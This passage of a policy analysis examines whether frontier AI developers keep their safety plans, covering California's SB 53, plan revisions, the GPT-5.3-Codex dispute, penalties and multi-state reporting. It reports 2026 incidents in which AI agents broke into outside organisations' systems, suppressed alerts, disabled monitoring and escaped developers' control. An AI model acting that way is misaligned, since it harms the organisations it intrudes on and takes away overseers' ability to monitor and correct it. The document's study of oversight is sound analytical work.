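The companies' shared reason for loosening their plans, that a developer who stops alone will fall behind its rivals, is also an argument for a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund make this point in criticizing Anthropic, which they thought in March 2026 was doing less to promote regulation than its own reasoning required. But a rule made in California or Washington would not bind a developer in China that sells nothing in the United States.

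### Breaking a plan and rewriting it

None of these revisions broke a plan. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to change its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic had to publish the new text before the change took effect and record the differences. A company that follows such a procedure has technically kept its word, even if it has removed the promise people cared about.

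The best evidence of actual breaches comes from Anthropic itself. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortcomings:

- it finished one round of tests three days late;
- it changed its test of models' ability to work autonomously without updating the policy, which arguably required an update;
- it left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests;
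- in one area, it did not design its tests to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and no outsider has shown otherwise. It deserves credit for publishing them voluntarily. Its response is more revealing than the lapses, because in two cases it missed a requirement and then relaxed it. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and it replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement because its methods couldn't measure the margin reliably. There were sensible reasons for both changes.

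Anthropic made a similar change in May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic explained that an employee who stole a model would add little to the dangers that ASL-3 addresses, which come mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's refusals. That may be correct, but a company that expected to fall short of its old standard would make the same change, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

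The timing of Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite raises the same question. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of sabotage to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. The rewrite had been under discussion for about a year, so it was not a sudden move to avoid this requirement. Anthropic also published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, as it had promised a few months earlier.

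This part of the record gives Vance's side some support. Anthropic says that the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous biological content, and that it applied the stronger safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It found the ASL-3 safeguards feasible "at reasonable costs". The company appears to have kept its promise when the costs were reasonable, and to have removed the more demanding one before it had to carry it out. One company's history can't show how the whole industry will behave, but Anthropic's plan scored highest in SaferAI's study, so there is little reason to expect better from the others.

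### The pauses of 2026

Some developers also slowed their training in 2026, although no law required it. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. WPXI reported in the autumn that Anthropic had delayed the training of its latest model over safety concerns. Both companies lost time in a close race as a result.

The pauses are harder to credit to the safety plans. If a plan causes a pause, the company should stop when a test result crosses a threshold and be able to point to the clause that made it stop. OpenAI paused the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It rated a model Critical on 1 September, which can trigger a halt under its framework, so the plan may have contributed. But the break-in gave OpenAI a strong reason to stop regardless of its plan.

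Anthropic's plan may not have required its delay. The version in force from July 2026 kept the two situations in which Anthropic must delay a highly capable model. For other cases, Anthropic wrote only that it "would strongly consider pausing". If neither situation applied, the company did more than its plan required, which is to its managers' credit but shows that the decision depended on them. Different managers, or the same ones in a worse financial year, could have considered a pause and decided against it without breaking the plan.

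Anthropic and OpenAI held back releases in June under government pressure. No statute on frontier safety required them to wait, but because of the pressure, the delays do not show whether developers keep to their safety plans voluntarily.

#### Evaluators by invitation

Outside evaluators are a better example of a voluntary step. In his first essay on pacing the frontier, in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators of the kind he now wants the law to require. In November, he reported that the work had begun. Anthropic's written policy didn't require this. In February, when the company introduced outside review of its risk reports, it had said that its current models did not yet need it, although it was already running trials.

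Anthropic had also been strengthening some of its own controls. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for an external review and to approve the reviewers. In July it loosened a smaller commitment, promising to show fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It cited the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. A fair count of revisions would need to include those that strengthen a plan.

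Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" to explain why a company would volunteer for scrutiny. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some researchers choose to work there because of it, and they tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice, he writes, and customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety plans similar to Anthropic's within months, which gives his explanation some support. But the same mechanism can work in reverse if researchers see Anthropic drop a pledge and still apply for jobs there.

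The evaluators also arrived at a time of unusual pressure, after the summer's break-ins and with several bills before Congress. A company that expects regulation has good reason to show that it can behave well without it, or to set an example that shapes the rules. This does not make the evaluators less useful, but what developers did in the autumn of 2026 is a poor guide to what they would do in a quiet year with no bill pending.

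### What would settle the question

The most informative case would be one in which a developer's tests show that a model has crossed a threshold in its plan, its safeguards aren't ready, and a rival is a few weeks behind, with no recent scandal or threat of legislation. The argument for leaving plans voluntary would be much stronger if the developer stopped and cited its plan, and much weaker if it rewrote the threshold that week. No public example from a leading company meets all these conditions. Anthropic's February rewrite of its plan makes such an example less likely there, because it removed the company's general duty to stop.

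Other evidence would be easier to get. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. If every developer commissioned such a review and published the findings, outsiders could count breaches without relying on developers to admit them. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could do something similar if they are allowed to publish their findings against the company's wishes.

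Developers could also record every revision of their plans, including the old wording, the reason for the change, and how close their models were to the threshold at the time. A company that loosens a rule years before it applies is probably learning from experience. If a company usually loosens rules just before they would restrict it, its plan offers little protection when the public most needs it.

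## Whether a legal duty changes what developers do

California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow their safety plans since 1 January 2026. After a month, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). After eleven months there is slightly more evidence, but most of it concerns what companies wrote rather than what they did.

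### Safety plans in the law's first year

All twelve companies on METR's list had published a plan before SB 53's duty began, so the law isn't the reason those plans exist. Its clearest effect on the companies' documents was to add a second set. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its voluntary policy, and OpenAI also designates a separate document as its plan under the act.

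Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of companies' voluntary safety plans. For each commitment in an older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the next version, or moved it to another document. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The sample covers twelve revisions by seven companies and happens to include six from before SB 53 took effect and six from after.

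| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Commitments added | 52 | 121 |
| Share of changes the company did not clearly announce | 60% | 67% |

The additions are the best sign that the law had an effect, since a developer that must address ten topics will probably write more. But Meta made 57 of the 121 additions. Companies still weakened, removed or moved most of the existing commitments they changed, 72 per cent in 2026 compared with 78 per cent before.

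The rise in unannounced changes doesn't show that the law made companies more secretive. Zhu makes no causal claim, because the figures come from three revisions before 2026 and five since, mostly by different companies. They exclude xAI, which published no accounts. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. The share of changes that went unannounced rose from 56 to 67 per cent at Anthropic and fell from 75 to 48 per cent at DeepMind.

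The coding also calls for some caution because Zhu was the only human coder and relied heavily on Claude models, which Anthropic makes. When other Claude models repeated part of the work, their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change or only hinted at it, but matched much more closely on whether a commitment had become weaker.

xAI revised its plan in June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, but found no account of the revision. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a justification when it materially changes its plan. If this document is xAI's plan under the act, and Zhu's search missed nothing, xAI appears to have broken one of the law's easiest rules to follow. xAI could reply that the act doesn't define a material change and that Zhu's definition isn't binding.

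The plans also still contain few specifics. Zhu found that companies repeatedly dropped numbers from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold at a substantial acceleration in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. A later version refers only to "historical rates", although the company said it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

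### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety plan. Nolan (2026) set out the arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

The dispute concerns a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that calls for protections against misalignment when a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity. These protections guard against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach High in this category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the protections in place before deploying the model.

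OpenAI answered that its framework hadn't required the protections for GPT-5.3-Codex. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the protections applied only when a High cybersecurity rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had included this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

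Critics disputed both halves of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before releasing the model.

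The wording seems to favour the critics, because the framework's list of safeguards for a High cybersecurity rating has no condition about autonomy. But a court would read the whole document and might find support for OpenAI's interpretation elsewhere in it. The list also ties these safeguards to large-scale *internal* deployment, so the state would have to find out how OpenAI's own staff used the model, which no outsider could learn from the published documents. It would also have to show that the older framework counts as OpenAI's legal plan.

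The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It has apparently brought no case over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

The episode shows publication working much as SB 53's supporters hoped. OpenAI had published both its plan and a report on the model, so a small watchdog could compare them in a few days, and the company felt it had to respond. But nobody with authority has publicly decided who was right, so developers still don't know whether they may settle an ambiguity in their own favour on the day they release a model. OpenAI could easily have avoided the argument by adding the autonomy condition to its plan and publicly explaining the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

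### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. Officials are supposed to learn of serious incidents through SB 53, but the public learned the best-known facts in other ways.

| What came out | How |
|---|---|
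| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed and told OpenAI, which announced it on 21 July |
| Anthropic's models had entered three outside organisations | Anthropic reviewed its own test runs |
| OpenAI's agents had interacted unexpectedly with US government websites | OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and disclosed it in September |
| Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI reported it in early October |
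| OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office |

The first of these is the most worrying for any system that relies on developers to report incidents, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, however strict the deadline. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when the victim told it, days later. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks.

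SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of the break-ins, even once it knew about them, because nobody was hurt. But the company may have had to report the agents that disabled monitoring. The act covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring outside a test, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes these agents as internally deployed. OpenAI may well have filed a report, but the public can't tell, because the state doesn't publish individual reports and its first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027.

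The figure of 80 emerged after Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed attacks. Bonta complains that OpenAI withheld detailed information about them and sent mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, California struggled to get the facts even with a subpoena, which is a stronger tool than anything in SB 53.

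Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in the summer OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. In making this request, OpenAI in effect accepted that the law had a gap. Monitoring would address the failure to notice such conduct, which a longer list of reportable incidents would not.

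SB 53 may have indirectly influenced OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to publish so much. A developer that publicly denied an incident would now risk a penalty for misleading the public, and its employees have legal protection if they report a serious danger. But both companies also faced angry victims, worried customers and several bills in Congress, any of which could explain their candour.

#### The lawsuit

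On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

The suit alleges that a developer broke its own safety rules, which is close to what SB 53 was written to punish, but its two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support that claim.

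Bonta may have preferred the older laws because of what a judge can order under them. Under SB 53 he can seek a civil penalty, whereas this suit could force OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

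The suit gives some support to Vance's claim that existing law can deal with careless developers, and it is a good example of what that law can do after a break-in that made headlines around the world. A similar suit would be harder to bring against Fennimore, the invented developer that switched off its monitor and faced no consequences, because the state would have to show a misleading statement or a risk to the public serious enough to count as a nuisance. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

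### Do binding promises become vaguer?

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why a company's lawyers might prefer loose wording. OpenAI could defend itself by calling its clause ambiguous, which would have been harder if the clause had plainly required the protections for every model rated High. A lawyer drafting the next version could cut the company's legal risk either by making the clause clearer and narrower or by leaving it vague.

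There is little evidence that legal duties are leading companies to make their safety plans vaguer. Companies were already weakening their commitments before any law bound them, and at a slightly higher rate than in 2026. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that left third-party evaluation to its discretion, and didn't mention this among the twelve changes it listed. SaferAI's 2025 study also found plans full of phrases like "may consider", so lawyers had less room to make them vaguer than the theory assumes.

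The separate legal documents are a better place to look for the law's effect. A developer can put its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and only what the statute demands in its compliance framework. The binding plan would then be weak from the start, so nobody would see it get weaker. Zhu found that Anthropic did the opposite with its commitments on security audits in its large revision of February 2026, moving them from its voluntary policy into its compliance framework, which is more likely to bind. But Zhu also found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework from its website, so readers can't check Anthropic's account of what it changed.

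#### Remedies

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text would do most of this automatically. Zhu tested the idea on a small revision of Anthropic's policy that made five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five, while Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly identify two. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. The duty would take developers almost no work and make it harder to weaken a plan quietly, though a company could still weaken one openly.

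Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California Governor Newsom published recommendations for much stronger rules on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut a model down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to build better AI.

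State standards would greatly reduce the incentive to write vague plans, because a developer that had to meet the state's baseline anyway would gain little from a weak plan. They would also have the problems of any adequacy standard, including whether officials can judge the safeguards. The legislature would have to pass them, and Newsom, who floated a special session in September, leaves office in January 2027. Still, it carries some weight that a governor who vetoed SB 1047 and then signed a transparency law now thinks transparency isn't enough.

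Outside auditors could also press a company to explain what a vague clause means. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose bill set up California's register of auditors, warns that auditors' contracts with the companies can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Auditors also have few standards to apply. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a survey of American proposals, finds that standards for assessing AI systems and the assessors themselves don't yet exist, according to many of the bills.

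### What a breach costs

A developer with annual revenue of 20 billion takes in about 38,000 a minute. The table shows how long this developer and a company that only just meets California's revenue test would each take to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalty under different laws. Amounts are in dollars, or in euros for the EU.

| Law | Maximum | Time to earn it at 500 million a year | Time to earn it at 20 billion a year |
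|---|---|---|---|
| California's unfair competition law | 2,500 per violation | 2.6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| SB 53 | 1 million per violation | 17.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | 3 million per violation | 2.2 days | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | The higher of 3 per cent of turnover and 15 million | 11 days | 11 days |

The total penalty depends more on the number of violations than on the maximum for each. If a court treated all 80 of OpenAI's reported losses of control as separate violations of SB 53, which is far from certain, it could impose at most $80 million. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would earn that in a day and a half. Under the unfair competition law, 80 violations by each of the two named defendants would come to $400,000. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled its users. If a court counted each misled user as a violation,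 400,000 of them would bring the total to $1 billion.

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if the fine F, multiplied by the probability p of having to pay it, exceeds the gain G from breaking the rule:

p × F > G

Suppose monitoring a model costs Fennimore $2 million a month in lost work, and the company thinks there is a one in four chance that the state would discover a lapse and win in court. The fine would have to exceed $8 million to make skipping a month of monitoring unprofitable. Even if the company were certain to be caught and fined, the fine would have to exceed $2 million, which is more than SB 53's maximum for one violation.

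A lawsuit can also hurt a company's reputation by exposing embarrassing internal messages, and it can tie up senior staff for years. These effects probably deter a large developer more than the fine does, but they too depend on the state bringing cases.

### Who would bring the cases

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties. The complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Attorney General Bonta, a rough indication of the size of the team behind California's largest AI safety case. His office is also investigating xAI over sexual images made with its Grok model and preparing to enforce new laws on chatbots and toys for children, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

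Bonta told Reuters that he was building in-house expertise through a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which relays the interview, gives no budget or staff numbers. Without those figures, it is hard to say whether California could run two cases like the one against OpenAI at once, or notice a less obvious breach. New York's office will at least have developers' fees to rely on.

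California's enforcers have done more than sceptics might have expected in a first year. They opened an investigation, served a subpoena and sued one of the world's most valuable companies within four months after it announced the break-in. But they did this after a public scandal. The February complaint, which involved no victim and depended on the meaning of a clause, has produced no visible result, even though a duty to follow a plan is mostly meant for cases like it.

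### Factories that had to write plans

Lawmakers have imposed this kind of duty on other industries. Starting in the late 1980s, many American states required factories to write plans for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals. Each factory had to study its own processes and set its own goals, much as a frontier developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) draws on the yearly reports that just over 31,000 manufacturing plants made to the federal government. She compared plants in 14 states that had these planning laws with plants elsewhere. Plants subject to the laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more than she would otherwise have expected, and they were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years.

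This is encouraging for supporters of SB 53, especially because most of these laws required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out. The study suggests that planning alone can change what managers do. One likely reason is that factories pay for chemicals when they buy them and again when they dispose of them, so a factory that examines its waste often finds ways to save money.

A frontier developer has less to gain than a factory does, because monitoring a model slows down the developer's engineers and most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise be attacked. The large developers had also been writing safety plans for years before SB 53 took effect, so they had probably already learned much of what they could from a first attempt at planning. If the effect in Bennear's study faded because factories made the cheap improvements first and then stopped, developers may likewise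 have made their cheap improvements before SB 53 took effect.

Her study would also be much harder to repeat for AI. She could count pounds of chemicals every year at thousands of plants, and compare states that had a planning law with states that didn't. AI catastrophes are too rare to count, and there are only a handful of large developers. Each runs the same models under the same plans everywhere, so states can't be compared in the same way.

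### Evidence due from 2027

The act's definition of an incident will be hard to defend if the Office of Emergency Services' first summary of incidents contains almost nothing, after a year in which one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If the summary describes events that the public never heard about, the reporting duty will have achieved more than now appears. The Attorney General must also publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

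The suit against OpenAI could produce more direct evidence, because the state will presumably ask for internal messages that might show whether employees treated the safety plan as binding. If a manager delayed a release because a lawyer said the plan required it, that would be strong evidence that a legal duty changes behaviour. The critics would have equally strong evidence if a lawyer suggested deleting a promise because it had become enforceable. Bonta could also settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex by suing, or by explaining publicly why he won't.

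From 2028, Illinois's auditors will have to report every material deviation they find from a developer's plan, which should give the first count of breaches that doesn't depend on a leak, a victim or an admission by the developer. Researchers can test the claim about vagueness sooner by listing the promises in each developer's legal and voluntary plans that are precise enough to break, then checking every year which plan they are in. To do this for Anthropic, they would first need the company to put the three withdrawn versions of its compliance framework back online.

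## Whether several jurisdictions can regulate the same developer

From January 2027, a large developer that sells its models in America and Europe will have to follow four sets of frontier safety rules, from California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Congress may add a fifth. The technology industry says that overlapping rules cost too much, and the Trump administration says that some state AI laws are unlawful.

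The table compares the four with the FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors introduced it in Congress in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits a year later | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Not enacted |
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations, plus $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
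| Publish the plan | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes | A summary, if needed to limit risk | Yes |
| Follow the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only under the voluntary code; the Act requires the company to reduce risk | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | Independent tests of models under the code, with exceptions | Every year; continuous for the largest developers |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ) | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 72 hours |
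| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

The American columns are similar because legislators copied one another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says the California and New York bills initially differed more, which raised fears of a patchwork of state rules, but Governor Hochul's amendments narrowed the gap. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the three state laws form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. His institute usually favours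 free markets, so the shared core of these laws has some support outside the groups that campaigned for them.

Illinois's deadline for reporting incidents is uncertain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says it is 72 hours, while CSIS says it is 15 days, the same as California's. A developer that reports within 72 hours would meet either deadline.

It is also unclear whether the federal bill's penalties are heavier than California's. The bill seems stricter because it counts each day as a new violation, but the Future of Privacy Forum, commenting on the same rule in the June draft, points out that the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. A state could allege several violations on one day, so the federal penalty might be lower.

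### A theft on a Monday

Suppose thieves copy the weights of the most capable model at Fennimore, the invented developer, and the company finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027. Fennimore sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU code. Suppose also that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act but left the state laws in force.

In one version of the story, the thieves haven't used the model and nobody is hurt. In the other, they have already used it to attack a hospital's computers, injuring a patient, and Fennimore learns this at the same time.

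| Rule | If nobody is hurt | If a patient is injured |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report due | Office of Emergency Services by Tuesday 16 February; an authority such as the police by Tuesday 2 February if lives are still in danger |
| New York | No report due | The state's AI office by Thursday 4 February, or sooner if lives are in danger |
| Illinois | No report due | State officials by Thursday 4 or Tuesday 16 February, or sooner if lives are in danger |
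| EU code | AI Office by Saturday 6 February | AI Office by Wednesday 3 February if the attack seriously disrupted the hospital, otherwise by Saturday |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce by Thursday 4 February | The same |

If nobody is hurt, the states' incident-reporting rules don't require Fennimore to report the theft, because they cover stolen weights only when the theft leads to death or injury. California's 24-hour rule doesn't change this, since it applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. Even if Fennimore knew that the thieves were planning an attack, that rule wouldn't require it to warn anyone. Fennimore might call the FBI anyway. It would have to report the theft if it had promised to in its safety plan, because California makes the plan binding.

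California's own law does not entitle the state to a report of the theft, but the federal bill covers it. If California's Attorney General opted in to federal incident reports, the state would learn of the theft from those reports.

In Europe, the code lists the copying of a model's weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory has five days to report it. A company that hasn't signed might argue that the Act itself doesn't require a report until someone is harmed. Such doubts may already affect what companies report. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a public library of software, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The paper suggests that legal uncertainty may be part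 of the reason.

#### What goes in the report

California requires a report to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The EU code calls for more in the first report: the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement, what the company has done, and what it thinks officials should do. A full analysis of the cause can come in a later report. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set the format by regulation, according to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

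Fennimore could therefore write one report to the European standard, add a line for California on internal use, and send versions to all the regulators. It would have to keep every version up to date. If it told New York on Thursday that the thieves took one model and Brussels on Saturday that they took two, it would need to correct the New York report.

The deadlines don't all start at the same moment. Suppose Fennimore's staff notice odd traffic on Monday, reasonably believe on Wednesday that a qualifying incident has happened, and confirm it on Friday. New York's 72 hours start on Wednesday. California's 15 days run from discovery, which Fennimore could argue was Friday. To be safe, a company would count every deadline from Wednesday.

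### Repetition and real conflict

None of these reporting duties conflicts with another, since Fennimore can report to both New York and Brussels on Thursday. The rules on safety plans are also compatible. One plan could satisfy all of them if it covered California's ten topics in the detail New York requires and added a section on manipulation for the EU. New York and Illinois require developers to register with the state. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes how the federal bill would also create a public register and require developers to tell the Commerce Department who ultimately owns them. Completing three forms about the same owners is tedious but possible.

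The industry has found clearer conflicts in other kinds of law. At a Washington event on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, complained of online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that he fears states will define AI products differently. Frontier developers could face this problem if a state adopted its own threshold, but so far the three states have used the same one.

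The United States and the European Union could conflict more seriously. CSIS notes that the American order of June 2026 that kept foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model also covered Mythos. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and most of its evaluators would be Europeans. If a similar American order were in force when the Commission demanded access, the developer could not obey both. It might have to withdraw the model from Europe, and even that might not end an investigation into what happened before the withdrawal.

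Replacing state laws with a federal one would not affect this conflict. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the same event that courts could resolve conflicts inside the United States through ordinary preemption, under which a state rule gives way if a company can't obey both it and federal law. This would remove real contradictions while keeping state duties that only add to federal ones, but companies might wait years for a judgment.

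### What compliance costs

Industry groups often say these costs are high but seldom estimate what a frontier developer would pay. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* warns of "massive compliance costs" from inconsistent state laws. CCIA argued against an audit requirement in New York, saying it would bring "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". CCIA's $600 billion estimate doesn't give the cost to an individual developer either.

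Without better figures, an invented example can at least separate the cost of having one safety law from the cost of having several. Suppose Fennimore needs 14 people to write and maintain its plan, prepare its reports and deal with one regulator, and two more for each extra jurisdiction. It would then need 20 people for four jurisdictions. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $8 million a year, including $2.4 million for the three extra jurisdictions.

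| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 staff | 1.6% of revenue | 0.04% |
| The six added by having four jurisdictions | 0.48% | 0.012% |

The real figures could be several times higher without making much difference to a company with $20 billion in revenue. They would matter more to a developer that had only just passed the revenue test. The FRONTIER Act's large tier could include a company with slightly more than $50 million in revenue over three years, and $8 million a year would be almost half of its average annual revenue. But the $8 million would be only 2.4 per cent of what such a company must be spending on AI to fall into that tier.

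The example leaves out auditors' fees, outside testing, safeguards and delay. Delay could cost far more than paperwork. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week, and postponing a release would put some of that at risk. The three state laws don't require official approval before a developer releases a model, but the EU code can delay a release if outside evaluators need more time. Developers concerned about delay therefore have more reason to object to the EU code than to the state laws.

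Keith reports Schruers's argument that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is plausible for state laws on chatbots or hiring software, which can cover thousands of companies. The main duties in the three frontier laws don't apply to small businesses, although a developer with little revenue that trains a very large model still has to publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

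New York's AI office will soon bill large developers for the cost of running it. Those bills will show how much one more regulator charges developers, but not how much each company spends on its own staff.

### One filing for several regulators

All three state laws contain a way to reduce the duplication, which Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains:

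1. A state agency names a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to use it files a declaration with the state.
3. The developer then meets the state requirement by meeting the federal one. If it breaks the federal rule, it has also broken state law.

California and New York let developers meet state requirements by following federal rules, but only for incident reports. Illinois also allows this for safety plans and audits. Officials in each state have wide discretion over which federal rules qualify, so a developer can't decide for itself that a federal filing is enough.

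The clauses apply only to federal standards, so California can't use its clause to accept a report made to New York or to the EU's AI Office. Because Congress hasn't yet passed a frontier safety law that requires developers to report incidents, the clauses save developers little or no work for now.

The FRONTIER Act's incident rules look like a good candidate for California to accept in place of its own, because they cover more events and set a shorter deadline. California would still want to check that the federal rule was quick enough in an emergency. The June draft would have been harder to accept because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. California would have lost those reports.

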